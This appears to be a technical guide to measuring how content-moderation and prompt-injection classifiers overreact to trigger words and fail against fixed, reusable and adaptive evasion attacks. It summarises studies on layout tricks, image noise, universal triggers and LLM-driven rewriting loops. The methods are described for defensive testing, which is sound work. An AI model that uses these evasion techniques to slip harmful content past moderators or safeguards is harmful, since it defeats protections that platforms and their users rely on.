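PromptGuard has the worst figure in the first column, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of the ordinary requests, so trigger words explain only some of its false positives. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case of overreaction to trigger words, because its false-positive rate was about three times as high on requests that contained them. However, the ordinary requests also differ from the NotInject ones in subject and style. Measuring how much the trigger word itself contributed would require testing a version of each NotInject request with that word replaced.

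Li and Liu also found that adding examples of attacks in under-represented formats to the training data made the overreaction worse. Their detector caught 76% of attacks instead of 70%, but the share of NotInject requests it flagged rose from 25% to 36%. Retraining with harmless sentences built around the trigger words then lowered that share to 13%. The operator should rerun the paired test after every retraining, even when the retraining is meant only to improve detection.

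Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the safety classifier Qwen3Guard flagged none of the requests with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. For Granite, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none. Each group has only 113 requests, so 3.5% is four requests, and small differences between models mean little. NotInject had also been public for almost two years by then, and developers may have trained on it or on something similar. An operator should write new pairs in the language of its own users.

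The problem extends beyond specialised detectors. Help Net Security reports that language models trained on human feedback, when used as classifiers, tend to flag harmless content that looks unsafe.

### When nobody has varied the feature

Researchers often have a record of real decisions but no paired inputs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is an example from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The study took 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers, and measured how often three language models from 2024 refused them. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

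The models themselves refused the requests, rather than a separate classifier, but the effect on the student is the same. The study is better than an artificial test in one respect, because people under real pressure wrote the requests. It shows that defenders who use attack-related words are refused more often, but it doesn't establish that the words cause the refusals.

Campbell and colleagues call the two sets of requests semantically equivalent, but they sorted requests by keyword and didn't vary the words within a request. Students who write "payload" are often doing different work from students who don't. The models refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and none about log analysis, and malware analysis involves more attack-related words. The researchers' own analysis also counts against a simple keyword effect. They trained programs to predict which requests a model would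 refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program given only whether a request contained attack words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. Campbell (2026) nevertheless attributes the refusals largely to surface vocabulary in the company's blog post about the study.

The study also probably overcounted refusals, because it detected them by searching the responses for set phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, this method found refusals in 50%, while human annotators found them in 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. The errors may therefore be more common for requests that use attack words, and the true ratio could be lower than 2.72.

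Campbell and colleagues did vary one feature, the claim of authorisation. Requests with such a claim ("I'm on the blue team") had a refusal rate of 21.8%, and when the researchers had the claims removed from refused requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is closer to a paired test, but it seems to have included only requests that a model had already refused. If so, the rate could only fall. In the table of 1,000 pairs, this would be like counting the flags that disappeared with no way to count new ones. The researchers could have filled this gap by resending the accepted requests without the claims, or by resending the refused requests unchanged to see how many were accepted the second time.

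Testing the main result with paired requests would be straightforward. Someone with security experience would take each request that contains a word such as "exploit" or "payload" (roughly 120 of the 2,390, judging by the published rates) and replace the word with a plain description. Others would confirm that the new version asks for the same help. The researchers would then send both versions to each model several times, and people would judge the answers.

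Observational figures are still useful for deciding what to test and for estimating how many people a problem affects. In the invented platform's normal traffic, the classifier flags 20% of harmless posts that mention the minority. In the paired test, it flagged only 6.5% of posts with the minority's name added. Other content in the real posts, such as quoted insults or reports of violence, may account for much of the difference. To check, the operator could remove the name from the real posts and see how many flags disappear.

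### Objections to paired tests

Swapping words can produce sentences nobody would write. "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church", and a classifier's reaction to such a sentence is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Garg and colleagues limited their test to short comments partly for this reason. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) criticises earlier work for relying on short texts or texts with only one identity term, and instead changes several terms together. The better remedy is to have people rate how natural each version is and drop the unnatural ones. HateCheck's annotators could mark cases as "unrealistic", and only 23 of 3,901 cases received even one such vote. This shows the sentences are plausible, but not that they are typical of what people post. A tester who uses both templates and edited real posts, as Hartmann and colleagues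 did, can at least check whether the results agree.

A harder problem is that the feature should sometimes change the label. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a classifier that treats them alike is wrong. Garg and colleagues expected this to happen mostly with toxic comments, so they concentrated on harmless ones, though they acknowledge exceptions such as "black power" and "white power". The model they had trained hardest to treat identity terms alike missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the identity term contributed to the toxicity.

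Having people confirm the labels resolves most such cases, if the tester is willing to discard pairs. The operator still has to decide whether to remove the overreaction. A word like "payload" may be more common in malicious requests, and a classifier that gives it no weight could miss some of them. Before changing anything, the operator should run the same substitution on violating inputs and count how many the classifier catches only because of the word.

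Critics can also say that a difference between groups comes from the threshold rather than the model. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 6% to 2% for one group and from 3% to 0.5% for another. The difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.5, but the ratio grows from 2 to 4, so the classifier becomes fairer by one measure and less fair by the other. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, fairness improved in some cases and worsened in others.

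One response is to use measures that don't depend on a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, a 2019 paper, develops several based on the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. These measures help show whether the fault lies in the model's scores or in the threshold. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective had an AUC of 83% on a collection of mostly implicit hate speech but missed 75% of the hateful sentences, while flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. The model could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more. The flip rate at the live threshold should still be the main result, because it measures the decisions users experience. Flip rates at a few other thresholds would show whether moving it would help.

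### How an attacker can use an overreaction

An attacker who can't edit a rival's post may still be able to influence what the rival writes. Somebody who posts abuse can expect the targets to quote it when they object, and in the HateCheck results, Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of condemnations that quoted hate. If a platform automatically removed posts based on such a score, the abuser could lose one post but cause several critics to lose theirs.

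In other systems the attacker can add text directly. If a classifier scores a whole discussion, a reply containing a word that triggers it may get the discussion hidden. If a prompt-injection detector screens shared documents before an AI assistant reads them, anyone with permission to edit a document could get it blocked by adding a harmless sentence. The attacker doesn't have to break a rule in either case, so penalties for prohibited content won't deter them.

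The net gap understates this danger because, in the test of 1,000 pairs, the 15 flags that the term removed partly offset the 60 it added. An attacker trying to get posts taken down doesn't care about those 15, so the relevant attack success rate is the share of previously unflagged harmless posts that become flagged, which is 60 out of 980, or 6.1%. Removed flags matter to somebody trying to hide a violation, which calls for a separate test on violating posts. An attacker who can see the decisions on trial posts may do better by concentrating on the kinds of post where the term works.

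The tester can measure the attack on a shadow copy. One set of test accounts publishes harmless posts and another adds replies or provokes quotations, while a matched set of posts gets ordinary replies. The tester then counts removals as well as flags, because human reviewers may restore many of the posts. This review takes time. If 5,000 harmless posts a day contain the term and it adds 4.5 points to their false-positive rate, reviewers get 225 extra posts a day. At two minutes each, that is seven and a half hours of work, and an attacker can increase it by getting more people to use the term.

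## Testing fixed rewrites and reusable patterns

The simplest test for evasion applies the same changes to a set of violating posts and counts how many the classifier stops catching. The tester chooses these fixed rewrites in advance, such as misspelling every third word or blurring an image by a set amount, and doesn't adjust them in response to the classifier's decisions. The test therefore takes little work and is easy to repeat on another classifier or a later version of the same one.

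### Running the test

The tester collects violating inputs, has people confirm the labels, and runs the unaltered inputs through the classifier. The flagged inputs become the test sample. The tester then applies each change at several strengths, such as to 5%, 10% and 20% of the words, and submits every version.

The stronger changes may make a post unreadable, so raters again have to confirm that each altered version still breaks the same rule. The result for one change at one strength is

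attack success rate = (caught inputs whose altered version passes and still breaks the rule) / (inputs caught before the change)

As in the specification for the invented platform, the denominator excludes inputs that the classifier missed from the start. Including them can badly distort the result. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 violating posts, and 270 of those pass after the change, so the attack success rate is 30%. A tester who counts every altered post that passes will probably include the 100 that were already passing and report 37%. The error is larger for weak classifiers. If a classifier catches only 600 of the 1,000, a change that does nothing will appear to succeed 40% of the time.

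Comparing catch rates before and after a change can hide posts that escaped because of it, since the change can also expose posts that the classifier used to miss. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) found that putting a space after every character raised one classifier's catch rate from 61% to 67%. Some offensive tweets may still have escaped because of the spaces, but the six-point increase doesn't show how many.

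### Simple changes to images

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of this kind on image-moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The test used seven image changes that need no knowledge of the service. Three alter the colours in a fixed way, and four add blur or noise at an adjustable strength. The whole study took about 600,000 queries.

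The researchers sent the same 1,000 pornographic images to all three services. To limit the blur and noise, they scored each altered image's structural similarity to its original, with 1 meaning identical. They used the most heavily altered version of each image that stayed above a chosen score. The percentages below are shares of the images each service flagged before any change.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
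|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged unaltered | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Missed after the most effective colour change | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Missed after the other two colour changes | 1.8% and 3.1% | 1.1% and 0.8% | 4.2% and 1.3% |
| Missed after one type of noise (similarity at least 0.6) | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

Amazon's service did much worse than the others on one colour change, but the comparison depends partly on how the researchers turned each service's output into a decision. They counted any label from Amazon as a flag, but counted Google's output as a flag only if it rated a violation at least "likely". The smallest figures may also mean little. Google's 0.8% is eight images. Submitting the unaltered images twice would have shown how many decisions change without any alteration.

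The researchers tested OpenAI's service on two more collections. The colour change that had hidden 8% of the flagged pornographic images also hid 21% of the flagged memes and 35% of the flagged images in a set covering sexual content, violence and self-harm. Self-harm images were the easiest to hide in that set. An operator therefore needs to measure the rate separately for each type of violation.

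The meme results also depend heavily on the denominator. Many of the 11,605 memes are harmless, and OpenAI's service flagged only 1,337 of the full set before they were altered. If every altered meme that passed had counted as a success, the success rate would have been about 90% instead of 21%.

Alecci and colleagues used each service's decision on the clean image as the baseline, because the collections' labels don't always match the providers' policies. But some of the flagged images may have been harmless, and changing their result from "unsafe" to "safe" would have corrected a mistake. An operator has its own policy and reviewers, so it can restrict the sample to images that the classifier flags and the reviewers agree are violations.

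The similarity score is also a poor substitute for raters. A colour change can alter every pixel without obscuring the subject, and a slight blur can make a meme's caption unreadable.

Testers should report results separately for each noise strength. When Alecci and colleagues dropped the similarity limit and counted an image if any tested strength hid it from OpenAI's service, the two types of noise succeeded on 99.6% and 100% of the flagged pornographic images. Those figures are based on many attempts per image and include versions that may be too degraded to be worth posting.

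### Text that people and machines read differently

Layout can hide a message from a classifier even when the message's words are intact. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (June 2026), Yang, Malloy and colleagues tested 249 harmful sentences of up to ten words. They scattered each sentence's words through a harmless review, such as one of a hotel or film, and used spacing, position and emphasis to make them stand out. A reader sees the harmful words as a group, but the classifier typically receives one stream of text in which other words separate them.

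The researchers first established which layouts people could read. In one round, 120 people compared 108 layouts in pairs. In the next, 250 people looked at texts in the best 21 layouts and typed out any harmful words they saw. The typing was necessary because some people who claimed to have recognised the whole message had picked out only a word or two. Ten layouts had a recognition rate of at least 80%, and the best reached 92%. Other participants saw only harmless texts and reported harm in about 3% of them, so people weren't just answering "yes". Participants had been warned to expect harmful language, though, so somebody scrolling through a feed would probably notice less.

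Yang and colleagues then tried the best layout on ten moderation systems. The table below shows the share of harmful texts that five of these systems flagged. The first and last columns give the range across five types of harm, and the middle column gives the range across three older attacks, which misspell or replace words.

| System | Unaltered | Older attacks | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 90–92% | 2–4% |
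| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 77–78% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 66–67% | 12–17% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 67–68% | 1–6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45–75% | 62% | 0% |

The paper counts an altered text as an evasion whenever the classifier fails to flag it. By this measure, the older attacks succeeded about 38% of the time against ShieldGemma. But ShieldGemma also missed 25% to 55% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the type of harm, so the older attacks may have had almost no effect.

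The effect of the new layout is too large to explain this way. Azure flagged 61% of the unaltered insults and 12% of the altered ones. If both rates refer to the same sentences, the new layout caused Azure to miss at least 81% of the insults it had flagged.

Most of this effect may come from diluting the message rather than from the visual cues. Mixing the harmful words into a harmless review without any cues got about 70% of the texts past Perspective, and the full layout raised that to 99%. A tester who wants to know which fault to fix should include the plain mixture as a control and ask raters whether they can still make out the message.

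Raters should also see the particular texts that pass the classifier. The 92% is an average for a layout, and the texts a classifier misses could be the ones people find hardest to read.

### Scoring success and preserved meaning together

Earlier researchers tried to combine evasion and preserved meaning in a single number. The best-known attempt is BODEGA, a benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built around four tasks: detecting hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. Each altered text receives the score

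BODEGA score = decision changed × semantic similarity × character similarity

The first term is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. The second is a score from 0 to 1 from a language model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the third, a program counts the fewest single-character edits that would turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. A text that changes the decision, with a semantic similarity of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.95, scores 0.76. The result for an attack is the average score over all the texts, including the failures.

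This keeps an attack that destroys the message from scoring well. One program that paraphrased whole sentences changed the decision on 82% of the news articles, but its output resembled the originals so little that its average score was 0.00. The strongest attack on the same task changed 90% of the decisions and scored 0.56.

However, the formula can give a low score to a faithful paraphrase. One in completely different words might have a semantic similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.3, so it would score only 0.27, although readers would get the same message. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that half the texts passed almost unchanged or that all of them passed in a damaged form. The score is useful for ranking attacks, but an operator who wants to know how many violations get through needs the success rate and the raters' verdict.

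Przybyła and colleagues checked 80 successful texts by hand and judged that 66 (82.5%) had kept enough of their meaning. They had picked the 20 highest-scoring texts for each task, so the rest were probably worse. Among the rumours, 8 of the 20 had changed too much. In a similar check by Rusert and colleagues, crowdworkers found that 31 of 50 altered tweets fully kept their meaning and another 17 kept part of it. The operator has to decide beforehand whether keeping part of the meaning is enough.

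The attacks in BODEGA try many versions of each text and use the classifier's responses to choose among them (covered in "Testing against an attacker who adapts"), so they aren't fixed rewrites. But a tester can save the versions that worked and replay them unchanged against later models.

That step is still needed when the new model is bigger. Przybyła and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, was better at fact checking than the much smaller BERT, yet the best attack on Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, for reasons the researchers don't know.

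### Testing whether one pattern works on many posts

A reusable pattern is a single change that alters the decision on many different inputs, such as a phrase that hides any post containing it. Once one attacker finds it, others can copy it.

Suppose the operator of the invented platform has 1,000 violating posts that the classifier catches. The tester splits them at random into two sets of 500, tries 200 short phrases on the first set, and picks the phrase that hides the most posts from the classifier. The tester then adds that phrase, unchanged, to every post in the second set. For comparison, the tester makes a separate copy of the second set and adds a new random phrase to each post, matching the chosen phrase's length and position. Raters confirm that all the altered posts still break the rules.

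| | Hidden by random phrase | Not hidden by random phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the pattern | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Not hidden by the pattern | 15 | 335 | 350 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The pattern hides 30% of the caught posts, and the random phrases hide 5%. The 5% estimates the share of posts that score so close to the threshold that any extra words would move them across it. The other 25 points come from this particular phrase, with a confidence interval of about 21 to 29 points. McNemar's statistic, which the previous section used for pairs, is (140 − 15)² / 155, or about 101, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

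If everyone who posted violating content used the phrase, the platform's catch rate would fall from 90% to 63%, and 2,700 more violating posts would get through each day.

The second half of the data matters because the tester picked the best phrase out of 200. Suppose all 200 were useless and each really hid 5% of posts. If the tester tried them on only 50 posts, the luckiest phrase would typically hide seven or eight, a rate of 14% or 16%. On fresh posts, its rate would drop back to about 5%. Near-copies of the same post have to stay in the same half, or the phrase will be tested on near-copies of the posts used to pick it.

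Researchers developed this method on images. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the 2016 paper that named the problem, reported single patterns of faint noise that changed a network's answer on most images, including images not used to build the pattern. Testing on held-out images is now routine. For example, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) builds patterns from 10,000 images, or 500 in a harder version, and tests them on 50,000 others.

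*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later study on a small image collection, compares a reusable pattern with random noise. The pattern changed the answer on 40% of the held-out images, and random noise had to be five times as large to do the same. These image studies generally count any changed answer as a success, but a moderation test should count only changes from "blocked" to "allowed".

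### Trying the pattern on other classifiers

The tester should next apply the same pattern, unchanged, to other classifiers. If it works on them too, an attacker could develop such a pattern on a freely available model and never send the platform a suspicious query. It would also mean that adding one of those classifiers as a second check might not help much.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), image patterns built for one network changed more than 53% of the answers of every other network tested. When Rusert and colleagues used one offensive-language classifier to guide their rewrites of tweets, the catch rates of other classifiers fell by 11 to 46 percentage points. In the worst case, a classifier's catch rate fell from 69% to 23%, so the rewrites hid at least two thirds of the tweets it had caught.

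By contrast, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports almost no transfer between four models that screen images for safety. Its attack makes harmless images look unsafe, the reverse of evasion. It succeeded on 76% to 86% of images against the model it was designed for and on 0.7% to 3.7% against the others. The paper attributes this to differences in the component that turns an image into numbers. Two products built on the same component might therefore share a weakness, even if different companies sell them.

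An operator can measure directly what a second classifier would add. In the invented case, if another model flagged 135 of the 150 posts that the pattern hides, only 15 of the 500, or 3%, would pass both. The operator would still have to check how many harmless posts the second model flags, and an attacker who knew about both models could look for a pattern that gets past both.

### Learned shortcuts

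Reusable patterns often exist because the classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlated with one label in the training data but wasn't the reason for it. If a phrase appeared in thousands of allowed posts and hardly any violating ones, the model may be more likely to classify a post containing it as harmless. The overreactions to harmless posts in the previous section often arise in the same way, from features that correlated with the violating label.

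The spam filters described at the start, which add up weights, show why one shortcut can affect so many inputs. Adding a phrase with a weight of −1.5 lowers any message's score by 1.5, whatever else the message contains. Every caught message that scored less than 1.5 above the threshold would then get past the filter. Neural networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but a strong association can have much the same effect.

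Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration for text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for short sequences of words that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer on any input. The search started with a filler word and repeatedly swapped in words that made the wrong answer more likely across a batch of examples. They then tested the sequences on examples they hadn't used in the search.

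One task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first sentence implied the second, one model was right 89.5% of the time. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced its accuracy to 0.03%, because it almost always answered "contradiction". Words like "nobody" are unusually common in the training data's contradictions, and the model had evidently learned to rely on them. When "contradiction" was the right answer, the best triggers the researchers found lowered the same model's accuracy by only about 8 percentage points.

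The triggers also worked on a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used to find them. Its accuracy on the first kind of pair fell from 91% to less than 1%. A fault in the data would explain this, since another model trained on the same data will tend to learn the same shortcut.

"Nobody" is an imperfect example, because putting it in front of a sentence may change its meaning. A second experiment avoided most of this problem by excluding words that express an opinion. The researchers found three unrelated words that cut a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%.

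The operator can look for a shortcut by counting how often a pattern occurs in allowed and violating training posts. If the pattern is heavily concentrated in the allowed ones, adding violating posts that contain it should weaken the association. Some evasions have other causes. In the layout tests by Yang and colleagues, the classifiers mostly lacked the visual information that readers used, and the researchers doubt that more examples would fix that.

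### Rerunning the test after a repair

Fixed tests are particularly useful for checking repairs. One attack in the study by Rusert and colleagues replaces letters with similar-looking symbols. It lowered the classifiers' catch rates by an average of 37 points, but by only 7 points after the researchers added a step that converts the symbols back to letters. An operator can keep the altered posts and test every new version on them, since retraining or changing the threshold may bring back an old weakness.

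In the invented case, a repair has worked if the phrase now hides about as many of the 500 held-out posts as random phrases do. As with the identity terms, the tester should keep those posts and some variants of the phrase secret from the engineers. The tester should also add the phrase to harmless posts to check that the classifier hasn't started flagging them.

Even a perfect result applies only to the changes tested. If the phrase hides none of 500 posts, its true success rate is probably below 0.6%, but that limit does not apply to a phrase nobody has tried. The step that converted symbols back to letters did nothing to stop the word replacements that Rusert and colleagues had devised. Similarly, an operator who tested GPT-4o with only the three older attacks would have seen it flag at least 90% of the altered texts, with no warning that a new layout could reduce that to below 5%.

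## Testing against an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attacker uses the classifier's earlier responses to revise each attempt. People do this without technical skill. For example, after a platform removes a post, the user changes a few words and tries again. A fixed list of rewrites can't show whether repeated revisions would eventually get past the classifier. An adaptive test checks this by having an attacker, usually a language model, make and revise attempts against a shadow copy of the classifier.

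### The loop

The tester starts with a violating post that the classifier flags. The attacker rewrites the post, and the classifier decides whether to flag the new version. A separate judge, either a person or a model, checks whether the rewrite still breaks the same rule and conveys the same message. The attacker uses both results to write the next version, disguising the message better if the classifier flagged the rewrite, or less if the rewrite passed but the judge could no longer find the message.

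The loop ends when a rewrite satisfies both conditions or the attacker runs out of attempts. Every submission should count towards the query budget, including the garbled ones, because a real platform would have received those too.

An attacker can work on one post at a time or develop a single strategy for many similar posts. Developing a single strategy is an adaptive version of the search for a reusable pattern, so the tester again needs to measure the final strategy on held-out posts.

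### Feedback and the query budget

Hiding the classifier's scores makes it harder for both people and automated searches to find attacks. Nasr and colleagues explain that a program told only whether each attack worked does little better than random guessing. They worked around this by using another language model to read the target system's response to each attempt and rate the progress from 1 to 10. An operator who hides the scores but sends users a detailed reason for each removal may therefore still be giving attackers much of the information the scores would have provided.

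The query budget can also change which attack looks strongest. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed 50 queries per text because estimates of how often social media sites let a user post range from 10 to 100 times a day. Their program, TREPAT, prompts a language model to rephrase a text, breaks the result into small changes, and tries combinations of them, keeping the versions that lower the classifier's score the most.

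The researchers compared TREPAT with BERT-ATTACK, the best method overall in the earlier BODEGA study, which didn't limit queries. BERT-ATTACK first checks how the classifier responds when each word is removed. The news articles in the test averaged 709 words, so 50 queries weren't enough even for this step, and BERT-ATTACK changed none of a BERT-based classifier's decisions. A simpler version of TREPAT, which submits the rephrasings whole, changed 30%. On propaganda passages averaging 24 words, BERT-ATTACK scored as well as the full TREPAT. A third method began to show its advantage only at 250 queries per text. An operator who tries one method at one query limit could easily get a low success rate because the method doesn't suit that limit.

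Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful rewrites with those of the best competing method, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This judgement was relative, so both versions could have lost something important.

TREPAT's query limit is realistic, but its feedback isn't, because it receives the classifier's score. Przybyła and colleagues chose this so that the program would be more useful to operators than to attackers. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, allowed only yes-or-no feedback and ten queries. One language model rewrote the text, and another revised the first model's instructions after each result. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against an older system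 that looked up evidence by matching words. An operator therefore can't rely on hidden scores and a strict query limit to protect a poor system, but this target was especially weak, so ten yes-or-no answers may not usually be enough.

### Success by number of attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

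If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a post through, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But some posts are easier to disguise than others. Suppose two fifths of them have a 5% chance per attempt and the rest have no chance. The average is still 2%, but only about 37% of the posts will get through within 50 attempts.

| Attempts per post | Every post has a 2% chance | 40% of posts have a 5% chance, the rest none |
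|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% |
| 50 | 64% | 37% |
| 200 | 98% | 40% |

Ten attempts on each of 400 posts wouldn't be enough to reliably tell these two cases apart, even though at 200 attempts per post one classifier stops almost nothing and the other stops 60%. So a tester can't use the formula to predict the results of many attempts per post from just a few. If the attacker learns from failures, the formula errs in the opposite direction, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

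Testers should run the attack to the full budget and plot, for each number of attempts, the share of all tested posts for which at least one rewrite has succeeded so far. The denominator must include posts that never get through. An average number of attempts per success usually leaves them out, which can make a classifier that stops most attacks look as weak as one that stops none.

The specification for the invented platform allowed five rewrites per post and set a pass mark of 33 successes in 400. Suppose the operator gives the same 400 posts to an automated attacker and lets it continue to 100 attempts:

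| Attempts per post | Posts with a success so far | Share of 400 | Platform's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.0% | 88% |
| 5 | 31 | 7.8% | 83% |
| 10 | 58 | 14.5% | 77% |
| 50 | 124 | 31.0% | 62% |
| 100 | 128 | 32.0% | 61% |

The classifier barely passes when an attacker gets five attempts. That limit comes from the rule that suspends an account after five removals, but a second account costs the attacker a dollar. With two accounts per post, the catch rate falls below the operator's 80% minimum. The operator could respond by making accounts harder to get instead of changing the model, an option they would not have seen from a single success rate.

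The curve is almost flat between 50 and 100 attempts. This may mean that the remaining posts are hard to disguise, or only that this attacker has stopped finding new ways to disguise them. An attacker can make sudden progress after a long flat stretch, as Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells testing tools. They tested various defences by having a program try to extract secrets from a chatbot, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, the program had fully broken only the undefended chatbot. When it continued, five of the defences failed between rounds 39 and 277, each suddenly after a long period with almost no progress. A test that stopped at 250 attempts would have missed all five failures. The first defence to fail, after about 390 attempts, screened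 incoming messages with fixed rules and a classifier. However, extracting secrets is a different task from evading moderation, and the order in which the defences failed may be partly luck.

### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, is the largest adaptive test of text moderation described here. The researchers collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms that users had reported after the posts got past moderation. Moderation specialists labelled each post with the rule it broke, its plain meaning and the kind of disguise it used. The researchers then grouped the posts into 229 clusters, each containing 5 to 25 posts with similar messages and disguises.

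The attacker develops one written strategy per cluster. In each of twelve rounds, a language model uses the strategy to rewrite every post in the cluster, and the moderator under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a short reason. A comparison model scores how recognisable the harmful message still is, from 0 to 1. A third model reads these results and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it achieves a higher average score across the cluster. A rewrite counts as a success if the moderator lets it through and its comparison score is at least 0.5.

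Over twelve rounds, the attacker sees more than 250 decisions, because a cluster contains about 22 posts on average. It also sees the moderator's reasons, which is more than most platforms tell their users.

The researchers tested seven leading language models as moderators. They also submitted the original posts without any rewriting:

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Success after twelve rounds | Caught posts that later escaped (at least) |
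|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 76% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 80% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 68% |

The average success rate of 80.3% is calculated over all posts, including those that the moderators missed at the start. The last column corrects for this by giving a minimum success rate for the posts they initially caught. It assumes that every post a moderator missed at the start also counted as a success at the end, so the remaining successes must have come from caught posts. On average, at least 68% of the caught posts were successes, which is still very high.

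The seven moderators caught every unaltered post in a cluster promoting gambling sites, but after twelve rounds the attack's average success rate there was 86%. Testing only the original posts would not have revealed this weakness, although the cluster is one of the ten most vulnerable and so isn't typical. Abusive posts were the hardest to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornographic posts.

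The attacker's success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The attacker kept a new strategy only if it did better on the same set of posts. The results were measured on those posts, so a finished strategy might do worse on new ones.

### How much of the result is due to the attacker

In the main experiment, a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did the rewriting, judged the meaning and revised the strategies. Jian and colleagues chose it partly because it is less cautious about such requests than the leading models. They then repeated the test with two other models in these roles, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro:

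| Model acting as attacker | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29% |

Gemini was the moderator in every test. An operator who had tested it only against GPT-5.5 might have called it robust, even though it missed 37.1% of the posts before anyone rewrote them. A program that returned every post unchanged would have evaded Gemini more often than GPT-5.5 did, and nearly as often as Qwen3-32B.

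GPT-5.5 had the lowest figure because it refused, made the text harmless or returned a warning for 79.49% of requests. About 60% of the rewrites it did attempt succeeded, although it may have attempted only the milder ones. A tester should therefore report refusals separately and not count them as successful defences.

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the classifier. Operators can compare two classifiers if the same attacker tests both, but a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker produced it. In this experiment the rate also depends on the judge, because each model that replaced the attacker also replaced the judge. Some of the gap between 73.0% and 39.9% could come from stricter judging of whether rewrites were still readable.

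Fitting the rewrites to one moderator explains only part of their success. When the researchers tested rewrites developed against one of three leading models on the other two, 49% to 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the original target. The new targets would have missed about a third of the posts without any rewriting, so not all of those successes are due to the rewriting.

### Checking the judge

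To check the comparison model, people read 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and decided whether each still conveyed the harmful message:

| | People: still harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model: still harmful | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Comparison model: not harmful | 128 | 38 | 166 |
| Total | 356 | 82 | 438 |

When the comparison model counted a rewrite as harmful, people agreed 83.8% of the time. But it recognised only 64.0% of the rewrites that people considered harmful. Its overall agreement with people was 60.7%, and a program that answered "harmful" every time would have reached 81.3%. (The counts don't quite fit the published sampling plan, which put only 260 rewrites in the group of 272.)

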